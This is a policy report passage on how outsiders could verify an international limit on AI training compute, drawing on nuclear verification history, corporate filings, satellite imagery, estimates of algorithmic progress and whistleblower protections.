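Software translates Chinese well enough for searching but makes mistakes that can mislead an analyst. Ji found that a search for "nuclear force" may return passages about "hardcore power", because the Chinese phrases share characters. DeepL, a translation program, translated a classical expression for "how much" as "geometry" in a headline questioning how real NATO's spending increases were.

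A correct translation can still mislead readers who misjudge its source. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fake News about Chinese Nuclear Weapons* describes foreign reports of an "official announcement" about a DF-41 missile brigade. The source was a *Global Times* commentary, which said there was no authoritative information on whether the brigade existed.

Chinese sources have become harder to access since about 2021, when China's Data Security Law took effect. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, cut many foreign subscribers off from theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Qichacha, a popular company registry service, may now require a mainland Chinese IP address. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that such losses matter most for questions about the economy and leaders' intentions,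 where open sources usually provide the basic evidence. The Global Investigative Journalism Network still considers it possible to report on Chinese companies with the right tools.

The losses also make trends harder to interpret. If the PLA published half as many AI tenders next year, it might be buying less or publishing a smaller share of its tenders. Researchers can save dated copies, but only of records they can access.

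### How Chinese experts read the outsiders' work

After the Yumen find, Lewis said the silos were probably for the DF-41. In Global Times' *WashPost-quoted researcher amateur to say suspected silos are for DF-41* (2021), Hu Xijin, then the newspaper's editor, called Lewis an amateur and argued that it made no sense to put a mobile, solid-fuel missile in a silo. He also advised the government neither to confirm nor deny the report. The Pentagon now thinks the loaded silos hold DF-31-class missiles, so Lewis may have been wrong about the type. But those missiles also use solid fuel and have mobile versions, so Hu's argument would have ruled them out too.

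Two Chinese military commentators also dismissed the find in the South China Morning Post's *Is China building a vast network of nuclear missile silos?* Song Zhongping, a former PLA instructor, said silos were obsolete. Zhou Chenming, based in Beijing, said one warhead could destroy them all, which is implausible for silos 3 kilometers apart across such a large area. Neither explained what else the sites might be.

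Tong Zhao, then at the Carnegie-Tsinghua center in Beijing, suggested that Chinese leaders might have concluded that a bigger arsenal would make rivals respect China and show more restraint. Outsiders have much less evidence about motives than about the silos themselves. Kulacki (2024), in *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article*, points out that analysts can judge satellite images of silos fairly objectively, but interpreting Chinese texts to learn why China is building them is more subjective.

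No Chinese civil-society group appears to publish comparable estimates for individual American AI data centers. Such a group would have plenty of source material, since American permits and securities filings are open to anyone. Chinese readers can already use Epoch AI's catalog, but they would have to trust an American organization's figures or check them on their own. A few Chinese researchers may be learning the methods. Korda reports that the federation's 2026 training course in open-source nuclear analysis included participants from China.

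## Company disclosures, securities filings and capital spending

American companies publish a lot about their data centers, mostly because investors, air regulators or electricity customers have a right to know. An outsider can assess each statement as IAEA inspectors assess a state's declaration, by asking whether it is correct and complete. Inspectors can visit the site and count, but outsiders have to compare the statement with images or with what another party to the same deal has published.

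Nuclear analysts had few company disclosures, securities filings or capital spending figures to work with, because weapons programs rarely had shareholders. DuPont, the chemical company that built the American plutonium plant at Hanford during the Second World War, did have shareholders. But it worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the money came from funds that most members of Congress knew nothing about.

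### What a false statement would cost

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, usually on Form S-1. If the prospectus contains an important error, buyers can sue the company even if the mistake was honest. The chief executive and finance chief certify the figures in quarterly reports, and knowingly certifying false ones is a crime. Executives speak more freely on earnings calls, where they answer questions from financial analysts. Fraud law still applies there, but it largely protects forecasts that come with suitable warnings. A statement that a company has installed 100,000 chips is therefore better evidence than a promise to install them next year, even if the same person makes both on the same call.

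| Source | What it can reveal | What stands behind it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Contracts, spending commitments, sometimes chips and megawatts | Investors can sue over honest errors too |
| Quarterly report | Revenue, capital spending, dependence on large customers | Executives certify it; investors who sue for fraud must show intent or recklessness |
| Earnings call | Plans and reasons for spending | Fraud law, with protection for forecasts |
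| Supplier's accounts | Orders from a company that may publish nothing itself | The supplier is liable, but its customer isn't |
| Air-quality permit | Generators, turbines, sometimes blueprints | Knowingly false statements are a crime |
| Utility notice | Grid power supplied or requested | Mostly the utility's regulator and reputation |
| Press release or social media post | Milestones | Fraud law if it misleads investors, otherwise very little |

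Epoch AI also uses less obvious documents. It learned the power capacity and number of chips at OpenAI's Abilene site from a 2024 "impact report" by the developer, Crusoe. It found useful details of another Crusoe site in a tax agreement. But local governments differ in what they put online, and a company can change its plans after getting a permit.

### Checking claims against images

Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists found a satellite image taken the day before that showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil, confirming the announcement.

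Khazna reported in a press release on April 21, 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete. Images showed unfinished foundations on April 3, and builders still seemed to be laying concrete slabs on May 28 and June 10. What looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The federation concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". An agreement that relied on construction milestones would have to define them by features visible in satellite images, such as a finished roof. The same press release gave a more realistic schedule, with the first phase expected to be finished in December 2026. Khazna had originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025.

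Elon Musk's claim about Colossus 2, xAI's second site in the Memphis area, was further off. In January 2026 he said it was running at 1 GW. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, too little for the site to have been using even half of what Musk claimed. Epoch AI puts its IT power at 239 MW that month, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June, about five months after his claim.

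SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, gave more modest figures in the prospectus it filed before selling shares in June. It described the first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using about 210 MW. Epoch AI's 239 MW is that 210 MW multiplied by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment, so it isn't an independent check on the filing. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article published months before the prospectus, provides a better check. It reports 119 chillers at the site in August 2025 and estimates that they provided about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 of these processors. The June figure is less certain because it relies on the prospectus's description of a planned expansion, and the cooling that Epoch AI could see would support about 850 MW.

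Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city utility, published a good deal about the power supply at xAI's first Memphis site, where an aerial photograph showed 35 gas turbines when only 15 were allowed. In July 2024 the utility marked an 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW substation on a satellite image. In May 2025 it announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for 150 MW more. The federation's report had estimated a third substation at about 150 MW only because it was roughly the same size as the second, and the announcement supported that estimate.

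The notice covered only power from the grid. Ontiveros and his colleagues estimated that the rented turbines at the site could supply about 240 MW, so an analyst relying on the utility's 300 MW would have missed about 44 percent of the potential supply. In IAEA terms, the notice was correct but incomplete as a declaration of the site's power. The photograph established how many turbines there were, but couldn't resolve the dispute over which of them were legal. The federation calls the 35 turbines a clear violation of xAI's permits, while xAI's supporters argued that temporary turbines needed no permit in their first year.

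### Reading the supplier's accounts

A supplier's accounts can reveal a project before the project's owner announces it. xAI was still private in 2025, but it rented turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which is listed in New York. Ontiveros and colleagues found that xAI accounted for 67 percent of Solaris's 1,700 MW order book, or about 1,140 MW. About 900 MW of this was for Colossus 2, which then had cooling for only 200 MW. By June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the site's power equipment could support about 900 MW of computing.

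These accounts were especially useful because the turbines for Colossus 2 had no permit to read. xAI had put them across the state border in Mississippi, where regulators let it run them without a permit for up to 12 months.

Investors' accounts help in a similar way. While Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was still privately held, Amazon's quarterly report listed $8 billion of notes it had bought from the company. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon also reported a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. An outsider could learn from this that a large delivery was under way, but not where.

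### From a chipmaker's revenue to its customers' chips

Analysts estimate chip sales by dividing revenue by price. Suppose a chipmaker reports $40 billion of data center sales in a quarter, of which $8 billion is networking equipment. The remaining $32 billion would pay for a million chips at an average price of $32,000, or 800,000 at $40,000. The revenue is audited or at least certified, but the average price is often a guess based on analysts' reports and the mix of products.

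Ownership is harder to estimate. Listed American companies have to disclose when one customer accounts for at least 10 percent of revenue, though they often don't name the customer. If an unnamed customer accounts for 15 percent of the sales in this example, it probably bought about 150,000 chips. But that customer may be a manufacturer that builds servers for somebody else. Analysts then have to make another estimate by trying to match the chips to the big cloud companies' capital spending. Google's own chips never appear as sales to its data centers, so outsiders have to infer their number partly from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps make them.

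This process can easily count chips twice. Epoch AI had listed Oracle's Nvidia chips under Oracle without properly subtracting them from the category "Other". Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that this inflated its world total by about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 5 percent. Two weeks after correcting the error, Epoch AI added an estimate for chips smuggled into China. No seller's accounts would list those chips under their final owner.

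### From capital spending to gigawatts

Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lasting things such as buildings and servers. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power consists of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction, land and utility work. An analyst can use the figure in reverse:

IT power (GW) = capital spending on AI data centers ÷ $38 billion

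SpaceX's prospectus offers a good test of estimating data-center capacity from capital spending. The company's capital spending on AI was $12.7 billion in 2025, according to the investor Tunguz, and $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. The total of $20.4 billion would pay for about 540 MW, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 490 MW for Colossus 2 in early April.

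The two figures are only 10 percent apart, but this is probably partly luck, since some of the money must have gone to the first Memphis site and some to chips that started work after April. The calculation also needs a separate figure for AI spending. SpaceX's total capital spending was $20.74 billion in 2025, as The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports, and about $10.2 billion in the next quarter. An analyst with only those totals would have calculated about 810 MW by treating spending on rockets and satellites as spending on data centers.

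What a cost figure includes also matters. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, an earlier draft of the prospectus put the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt. SpaceX removed the figure before filing. It very likely leaves out the chips, since it is one-fourteenth of Epoch AI's $38 million per megawatt including chips, and a little under a quarter of Epoch AI's $12 million for construction alone. Morningstar used the figure to calculate that SpaceX could recover the cost in less than a month from the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays it for computing. With chips at Epoch AI's prices, the same clusters would cost $18.6 billion, or about 15 months of those payments.

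### Anthropic's $895 billion

The formula fails for a company that rents, because the capital spending appears in its landlords' and suppliers' accounts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, which would buy about 13 MW at Epoch AI's rate. By June 30, it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

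Anthropic's spending commitments are a better place to look. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's November 2 filing listed about $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

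Dividing $895.4 billion by $38 billion per gigawatt would give a bad estimate of almost 24 GW, because the commitments are largely rent and service payments, some of which run until 2045. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom last five years, while some of its power contracts last 20. Over 20 years, a 1 GW site might need four sets of servers at $26 billion each plus $12 billion of construction, for a total of $116 billion. At that price, the same commitments would pay for less than 8 GW, even before electricity and the landlord's profit. The real figure depends on how much of the money is for long contracts, which the total doesn't show.

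Some of the spending may never happen. About $213.8 billion is for arrangements that the parties can end or that depend on conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But the $895.4 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed amounts. Only $69.8 billion was due in the following 12 months.

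Press reports of the first version, in October, gave a much lower total. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put it at $542 billion to $567 billion. Anthropic had left the overall figure blank in that version, and its measures overlapped, so reporters who added up different parts got different totals. An analyst who compared the October and November headlines could easily have concluded that the company had ordered more than $300 billion of computing in a week.

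The prospectus is much better evidence about who supplies Anthropic than about how much compute it has. It names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the main cloud suppliers, and lists deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Outsiders can partly check those deals against SpaceX's own disclosures. SpaceX had already disclosed payments of $1.25 billion a month, or about $45 billion over three years. Anthropic signed further deals between May and October, so the $120.5 billion figure is plausible.

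Spending can also rise faster than computing capacity. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Checking a limit on training runs would also require separating spending on training from spending on serving customers, and none of these dollar figures does that.

### What three state laws add

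California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose information about safety rather than finances. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Covered developers must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers.

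New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers above the same revenue level will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

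These laws would help only a little in verifying a compute limit. A developer that publishes the report California requires effectively admits to at least one training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but it doesn't have to publish the amount of compute, the number of chips or their location. The draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower, so a company could break it without being subject to California's law. Incident reports go to a state office, which publishes only anonymous summaries.

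### What investors don't need to know

Securities law requires companies to disclose material information, meaning information a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A treaty violation might cost far too little to qualify. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 278,000 H100-hours at half speed. It would cost roughly $830,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, or 0.005 percent of the $17 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026. Investors would care about a run a thousand times larger, which would cost about $830 million, but the company could still report it as part of one large figure for compute.

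The best documents may also be published late. Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus confidentially on June 1, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the public could not read it until October 26. By then the company was five years old and already one of the largest users of AI compute in the world.

Private and state-owned companies can avoid securities disclosure. Huawei belongs to its employees and DeepSeek is privately held, so neither has to file anything like an American prospectus. An agreement between the United States and China that relied on company filings would therefore give Beijing far more evidence than Washington. Negotiators could ask both countries to require the same declarations from every large owner of chips, whether or not it is publicly traded.

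They would also need declarations from tenants. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, and most cloud arrangements are less public. SpaceX's prospectus shows how much Anthropic pays each month, but an outsider can't tell which of the three was using a given chip on a given day.

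## Software progress that leaves no outside trace

Even a complete record of a developer's chips and training runs would show only how much computing it had done, not how capable its models were. The developer can build more capable models with the same chips by improving its software, and those improvements do not appear in satellite images or customs forms.

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something harder to measure. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do because developers have mostly made models more capable by training them with more compute, and inspectors can count chips. Inspectors could test a finished model directly, but its developer may have copied it by then.

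Training compute is a loose proxy for capability. Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-R1, which nearly matched it on some tests. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, which is one reason they set their draft treaty's limit as low as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

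### How little plutonium a bomb can use

Fissile material is a much more reliable proxy. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. This amount allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

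Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the significant quantity is not the minimum amount of material needed for a bomb, although people often call it that. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the bomb maker. The amount needed depends on the enrichment level, the design and the size of the explosion, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). Better design can reduce it only so far, because too small a piece of plutonium loses too many neutrons through its surface. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg and modern warheads use perhaps 3 to 4 kg, so decades of work by the best-funded weapons laboratories have cut the amount by about a third to a half.

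### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It improves with better model designs, training methods and data. No known physical limit comparable to a critical mass prevents these improvements from cutting the compute needed by more than half.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their scores on standard collections of text. The score was the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. They then fitted variants of this formula:

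L = E + A/N<sub>eff</sub><sup>α</sup> + B/D<sub>eff</sub><sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove. N<sub>eff</sub> and D<sub>eff</sub> are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows at a steady yearly rate to represent better methods. A, B, α and β are constants.

If better methods double the value of each parameter every 24 months and of each token every 12 months, the compute needed for a given score halves every 8 months, because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Ho and colleagues found a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The compute needed fell about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

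Ho and colleagues extrapolated a total improvement of around 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, about twice what a steady 2.8-fold a year would give. But they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and they found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a tiny model match a much larger one.

Later estimates are mostly higher and less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, found faster progress than earlier work had. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, used models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it estimated how fast the least compute used to reach that level was falling. The median estimate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026),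 now guesses tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50.

Estimating software progress from only a few models can give absurd answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244-million-fold in a year.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates software progress at about threefold a year, based on the falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. This supports the lower estimates only indirectly, since models can become cheaper to run without any change in the cost of training them.

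### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested improvements by training small models with and without them. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other changes, the total stayed below 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

Their explanation is that most of the gain appears only in large models. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM, and its advantage over the LSTM grew as they trained bigger models. They extended this trend to 2023 training budgets and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long, because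 the LSTM experiments stopped at less than a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget.

If they are right, past rates are a poor guide to what would happen under a compute limit. Suppose a developer invents nothing and just trains a bigger transformer every year. Its efficiency, measured against an LSTM, keeps rising until a limit stops the models from growing. Ho's data come from years when training budgets grew about fourfold a year.

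An experiment with fixed compute is a better guide to progress under a limit. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes one that combined the public training methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per model. Efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. Better data alone gave a 12-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold from better model designs. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data (text written by other models), so the 1.57-fold figure is probably too low for current methods.

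### One twenty-seventh after three years

Suppose an agreement bans training runs larger than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a capability needs exactly that much compute on the day the ban begins. If the compute required falls threefold a year, the capability needs one twenty-seventh as much after three years. The draft treaty would allow 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Running at half their peak speed, those chips would take two years to complete the original run but only 27 days to complete the one needed three years later.

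| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Compute needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Dwarkesh Podcast | 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 6 months |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 27 days |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 17 hours |
| 20-fold | MIRI, forecast for one year | 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | 2 hours |

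The last two rows are the least reliable, because they assume that a developer can shrink a training run by a factor of 1,000 or more without losing the capability. Even the threefold rate would be a serious problem, though, because 16 chips fit in two servers and no outsider could find them.

### Distillation, longer thinking and copied weights

A developer can also get around a training limit without inventing better methods. In distillation, it trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and so gains some of that model's abilities without repeating the training that produced them.

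Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, according to Epoch AI. Only the company selling access to the stronger model has the records needed to detect distillation, and the requests look like ordinary internet traffic to outsiders.

Epoch AI's patchy evidence suggests that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a difficult mathematics test and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself.

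The training involved can be very small. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model for one pass over that many tokens takes about 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or 13 hours on 16 H100s. That is less than a tenth of the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at which the draft treaty would begin monitoring, although this figure excludes the original training of both models.

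Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each problem. On some tests, early reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, did as well as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute. Daley points out that longer inference can add capabilities without a new training run. The extra inference needs chips, but outsiders couldn't tell it from serving customers.

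Anyone could also train an open model further, because its developer publishes the weights, the parameters that training has produced. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. An agreement would have to specify whether a model's earlier training counts toward the limit. If earlier training didn't count, a developer could keep improving an open model through a series of runs, each small enough to be legal.

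Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to train anything. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, which a 5-gigabit-per-second connection could send in 18 minutes. Inspectors have more time to detect stolen plutonium. The IAEA estimates that a state needs 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into finished bomb parts, and one to three months if the plutonium is still in used fuel. It bases its deadlines for detecting a theft on these times. A copied model works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore want strong security to keep weights inside data centers, but outsiders can neither provide that security nor check it.

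### Does software progress defeat outside monitoring?

The case against outside monitoring runs as follows:

1. The purpose of an agreement is to limit what AI can do.
2. Outsiders can observe only chips, buildings and other physical signs of computing.
3. Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing, and outsiders can't see the software improve.
4. Dangerous capabilities will eventually need so little computing that outsiders won't notice it.

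If all four are true, outsiders could do their work perfectly and still miss the violations that matter most.

Besides looking for physical signs, outsiders can read papers, test released models and hear from insiders. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency rely heavily on such public information. But a developer that was breaking an agreement would keep its methods secret, so these sources mainly help outsiders track progress that other people publish.

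The prediction that the required computing will become too small to notice is much more doubtful. Each capability may need a practical minimum of computing that nobody has measured. Ho would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. But outsiders already have trouble finding data centers below about 10,000 H100e, so a violation could use many more than 16 chips and still escape notice.

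Defenders of compute limits reply that finding better methods takes far more computing than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute. The shares at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. A secret program that had to find its own methods might therefore need four to ten times the budget of its final run. Gundlach and colleagues add that some improvements look unimpressive until tried at large scale, so a limit could also slow their discovery.

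This reply is good for a program working at the frontier but much weaker for one that copies known methods. Better data also helped in the small experiments described on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which were all far below the proposed limits.

Governments could also lower the threshold as software improves, as the draft treaty allows. To offset a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut it from 10<sup>24</sup> to 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in three years. Inspectors with access to the chips could enforce the lower threshold. It would not help outsiders, since a site with 10,000 H100s could complete the larger run in 28 hours and the smaller one in about an hour.

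Lowering a threshold is also politically hard. Moore calculates that if the IAEA cut its significant quantity for plutonium from 8 kg to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money. The figure for highly enriched uranium has not changed since 1980. An AI agreement might have to cut its threshold by more than half every year.

Scher and colleagues also propose restricting some research on algorithms and checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. If that worked, it would slow software progress itself, but satellite analysts would have almost no part in the checking.

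The most persuasive defense is that a temporary limit can still be worth having. The time it buys is:

Years = ln(M) ÷ ln(g)

M is the compute a dangerous capability needs divided by the compute the limit allows, and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If M is 100, the limit lasts about ten years when g is 1.57, four years when g is 3, and two years when g is 10. Even two years would give governments time to develop inspection equipment. But negotiators would have to choose M without knowing which capability to worry about or how much compute it needs.

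### When AI does the research

AI models that do AI research could make g larger, but public evidence of this is still indirect. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes a study of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors added very-high-effort code rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later. This suggests that AI is speeding up programming, but writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to better ways to train models.

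If AI took over the research entirely, each improvement could produce better AI researchers, which would find the next improvement sooner. In economists' models of this process, doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>r</sup>. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and tapers off if r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Ho thinks these estimates of r contain two errors with opposite effects. They are based on a rate of software progress that is probably too slow, which makes r too low. They also attribute to researchers gains that may have come from larger training runs, which makes r too high. Ho leans toward the view that compute is a strong bottleneck, but still gives about a 15 percent chance to something like a 100,000-fold improvement within a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026)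 argues that shortages of training data would slow such an acceleration but not prevent it. Another Epoch AI report suggests that even millions of AI researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

Automated research strengthens the case against outside monitoring, because a compute limit might stay effective for months instead of years and fewer human researchers would be left to report a violation. But automated researchers run on chips, and millions of them would need large data centers that outsiders could find. Much of their work would be inference, which a limit on training runs would allow, so finding those data centers would help enforce an agreement only if the agreement also limited total compute or what developers could use it for.

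## Reports from insiders and citizens

Some people who work at data centers and AI developers know things that satellites can't show, such as what a data center is computing or how good a developer's methods have become. An agreement could try to get these people to report violations, but whether they did would depend mostly on what would happen to them afterward.

### A duty, legal protection and a wider loyalty

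After the First World War, some Germans told Allied inspectors about breaches of Germany's disarmament terms. German courts tried them publicly for espionage and gave them heavy sentences, because the Treaty of Versailles had left the German espionage law in force. Szilard described this loophole in a March 1945 memo meant for President Roosevelt, according to *Global Fissile Material Report 2009*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

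Rotblat wanted the treaty itself to close the loophole. A clause would require every member country to pass a law making it a citizen's right and duty to report violations to an international authority. Telling that authority a military secret would then no longer be treason. Earlier writers had gone further. Lewis Bohn, of the RAND Corporation, wanted countries to make it a crime to conceal a violation. Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, paid by the accused government and returned if the information proved false. Rotblat was wary of rewards because they might encourage false reports.

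He also thought that a law would do little unless people felt a "loyalty to mankind" as well as to their own country. His evidence was a 1958 poll in six countries. In each, at least half of respondents said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Among scientists and engineers, 84 percent said they would, compared with 69 percent of others, though scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 percent of the samples. All six countries were democracies, and people who tell a pollster they would inform on their government may not actually do it.

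Insiders' actual behavior has been less encouraging. Ken Alibek joined Biopreparat, the main Soviet agency for biological weapons research, in 1975. His superiors told him that the work violated the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, but also that the United States had its own secret program. He stayed, and revealed the details only after leaving the Soviet Union. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet no senior employee defected to the West until 1989. Evidently, a treaty violation that many people know about can stay secret for 15 years if talking is dangerous enough.

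Supporters of Rotblat's idea had a chance to put it into law in 2017, when about 130 countries negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) called for a "Rotblat clause" that would require citizens to report prohibited activities and would protect those who did. A United Nations working group had already listed citizen reporting as a possible measure. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* records that the negotiators did not agree to the clause. The final treaty requires its members to punish people who carry out prohibited activities but not to protect people who report them. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the clause would not yet have protected anyone inside a nuclear weapons program.

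### What Vanunu knew and what it cost him

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Dimona, Israel's secret nuclear weapons plant, from 1976 to 1985. He photographed the parts he could enter and took the pictures and his notes to the *Sunday Times* in London, which published the story on October 5, 1986. By then Israeli agents had kidnapped him. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, ten of which he spent in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel did not let him leave the country. Whistleblower Network News' *Israel arrests Mordechi Vanunu, again* (2009) reports that the authorities arrested him in December 2009 for allegedly meeting a foreigner.

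Vanunu's account was valuable partly because outsiders could test it. He said the plant separated about 40 kg of plutonium a year, while Israel had publicly described the reactor as 24 MW. A 24 MW reactor running every day would make less than 8 kg a year by the formula Albright used for Yongbyon. Making 40 kg would take about 122 MW, so either Vanunu was wrong or the reactor was about five times as powerful as Israel had said. Physicists who examined his evidence for the newspaper thought it was genuine. He had seen how the plant made plutonium but not the arsenal, and they inferred that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons. Kristensen and his colleagues now estimate about 90.

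Even Rotblat's clause would not have helped him, because Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so he was not reporting a violation of it. According to Mian and colleagues, he said at his trial that he had wanted to force Israel to acknowledge its weapons and open the program to inspection. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

### Who told the exiles about Natanz?

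It is unclear whether the exposure of Natanz in August 2002 was a success for citizen reporting. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, which announced the site's existence, is the political arm of the Mojahedin-e Khalq, an exile group then based in Iraq, where the Iranian government could not easily punish its members. The group says it has its own sources inside Iran, but *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* cites "credible evidence" that a foreign government had obtained the information and used the exiles to release it. Several later accounts name Israel, though no public record settles the matter.

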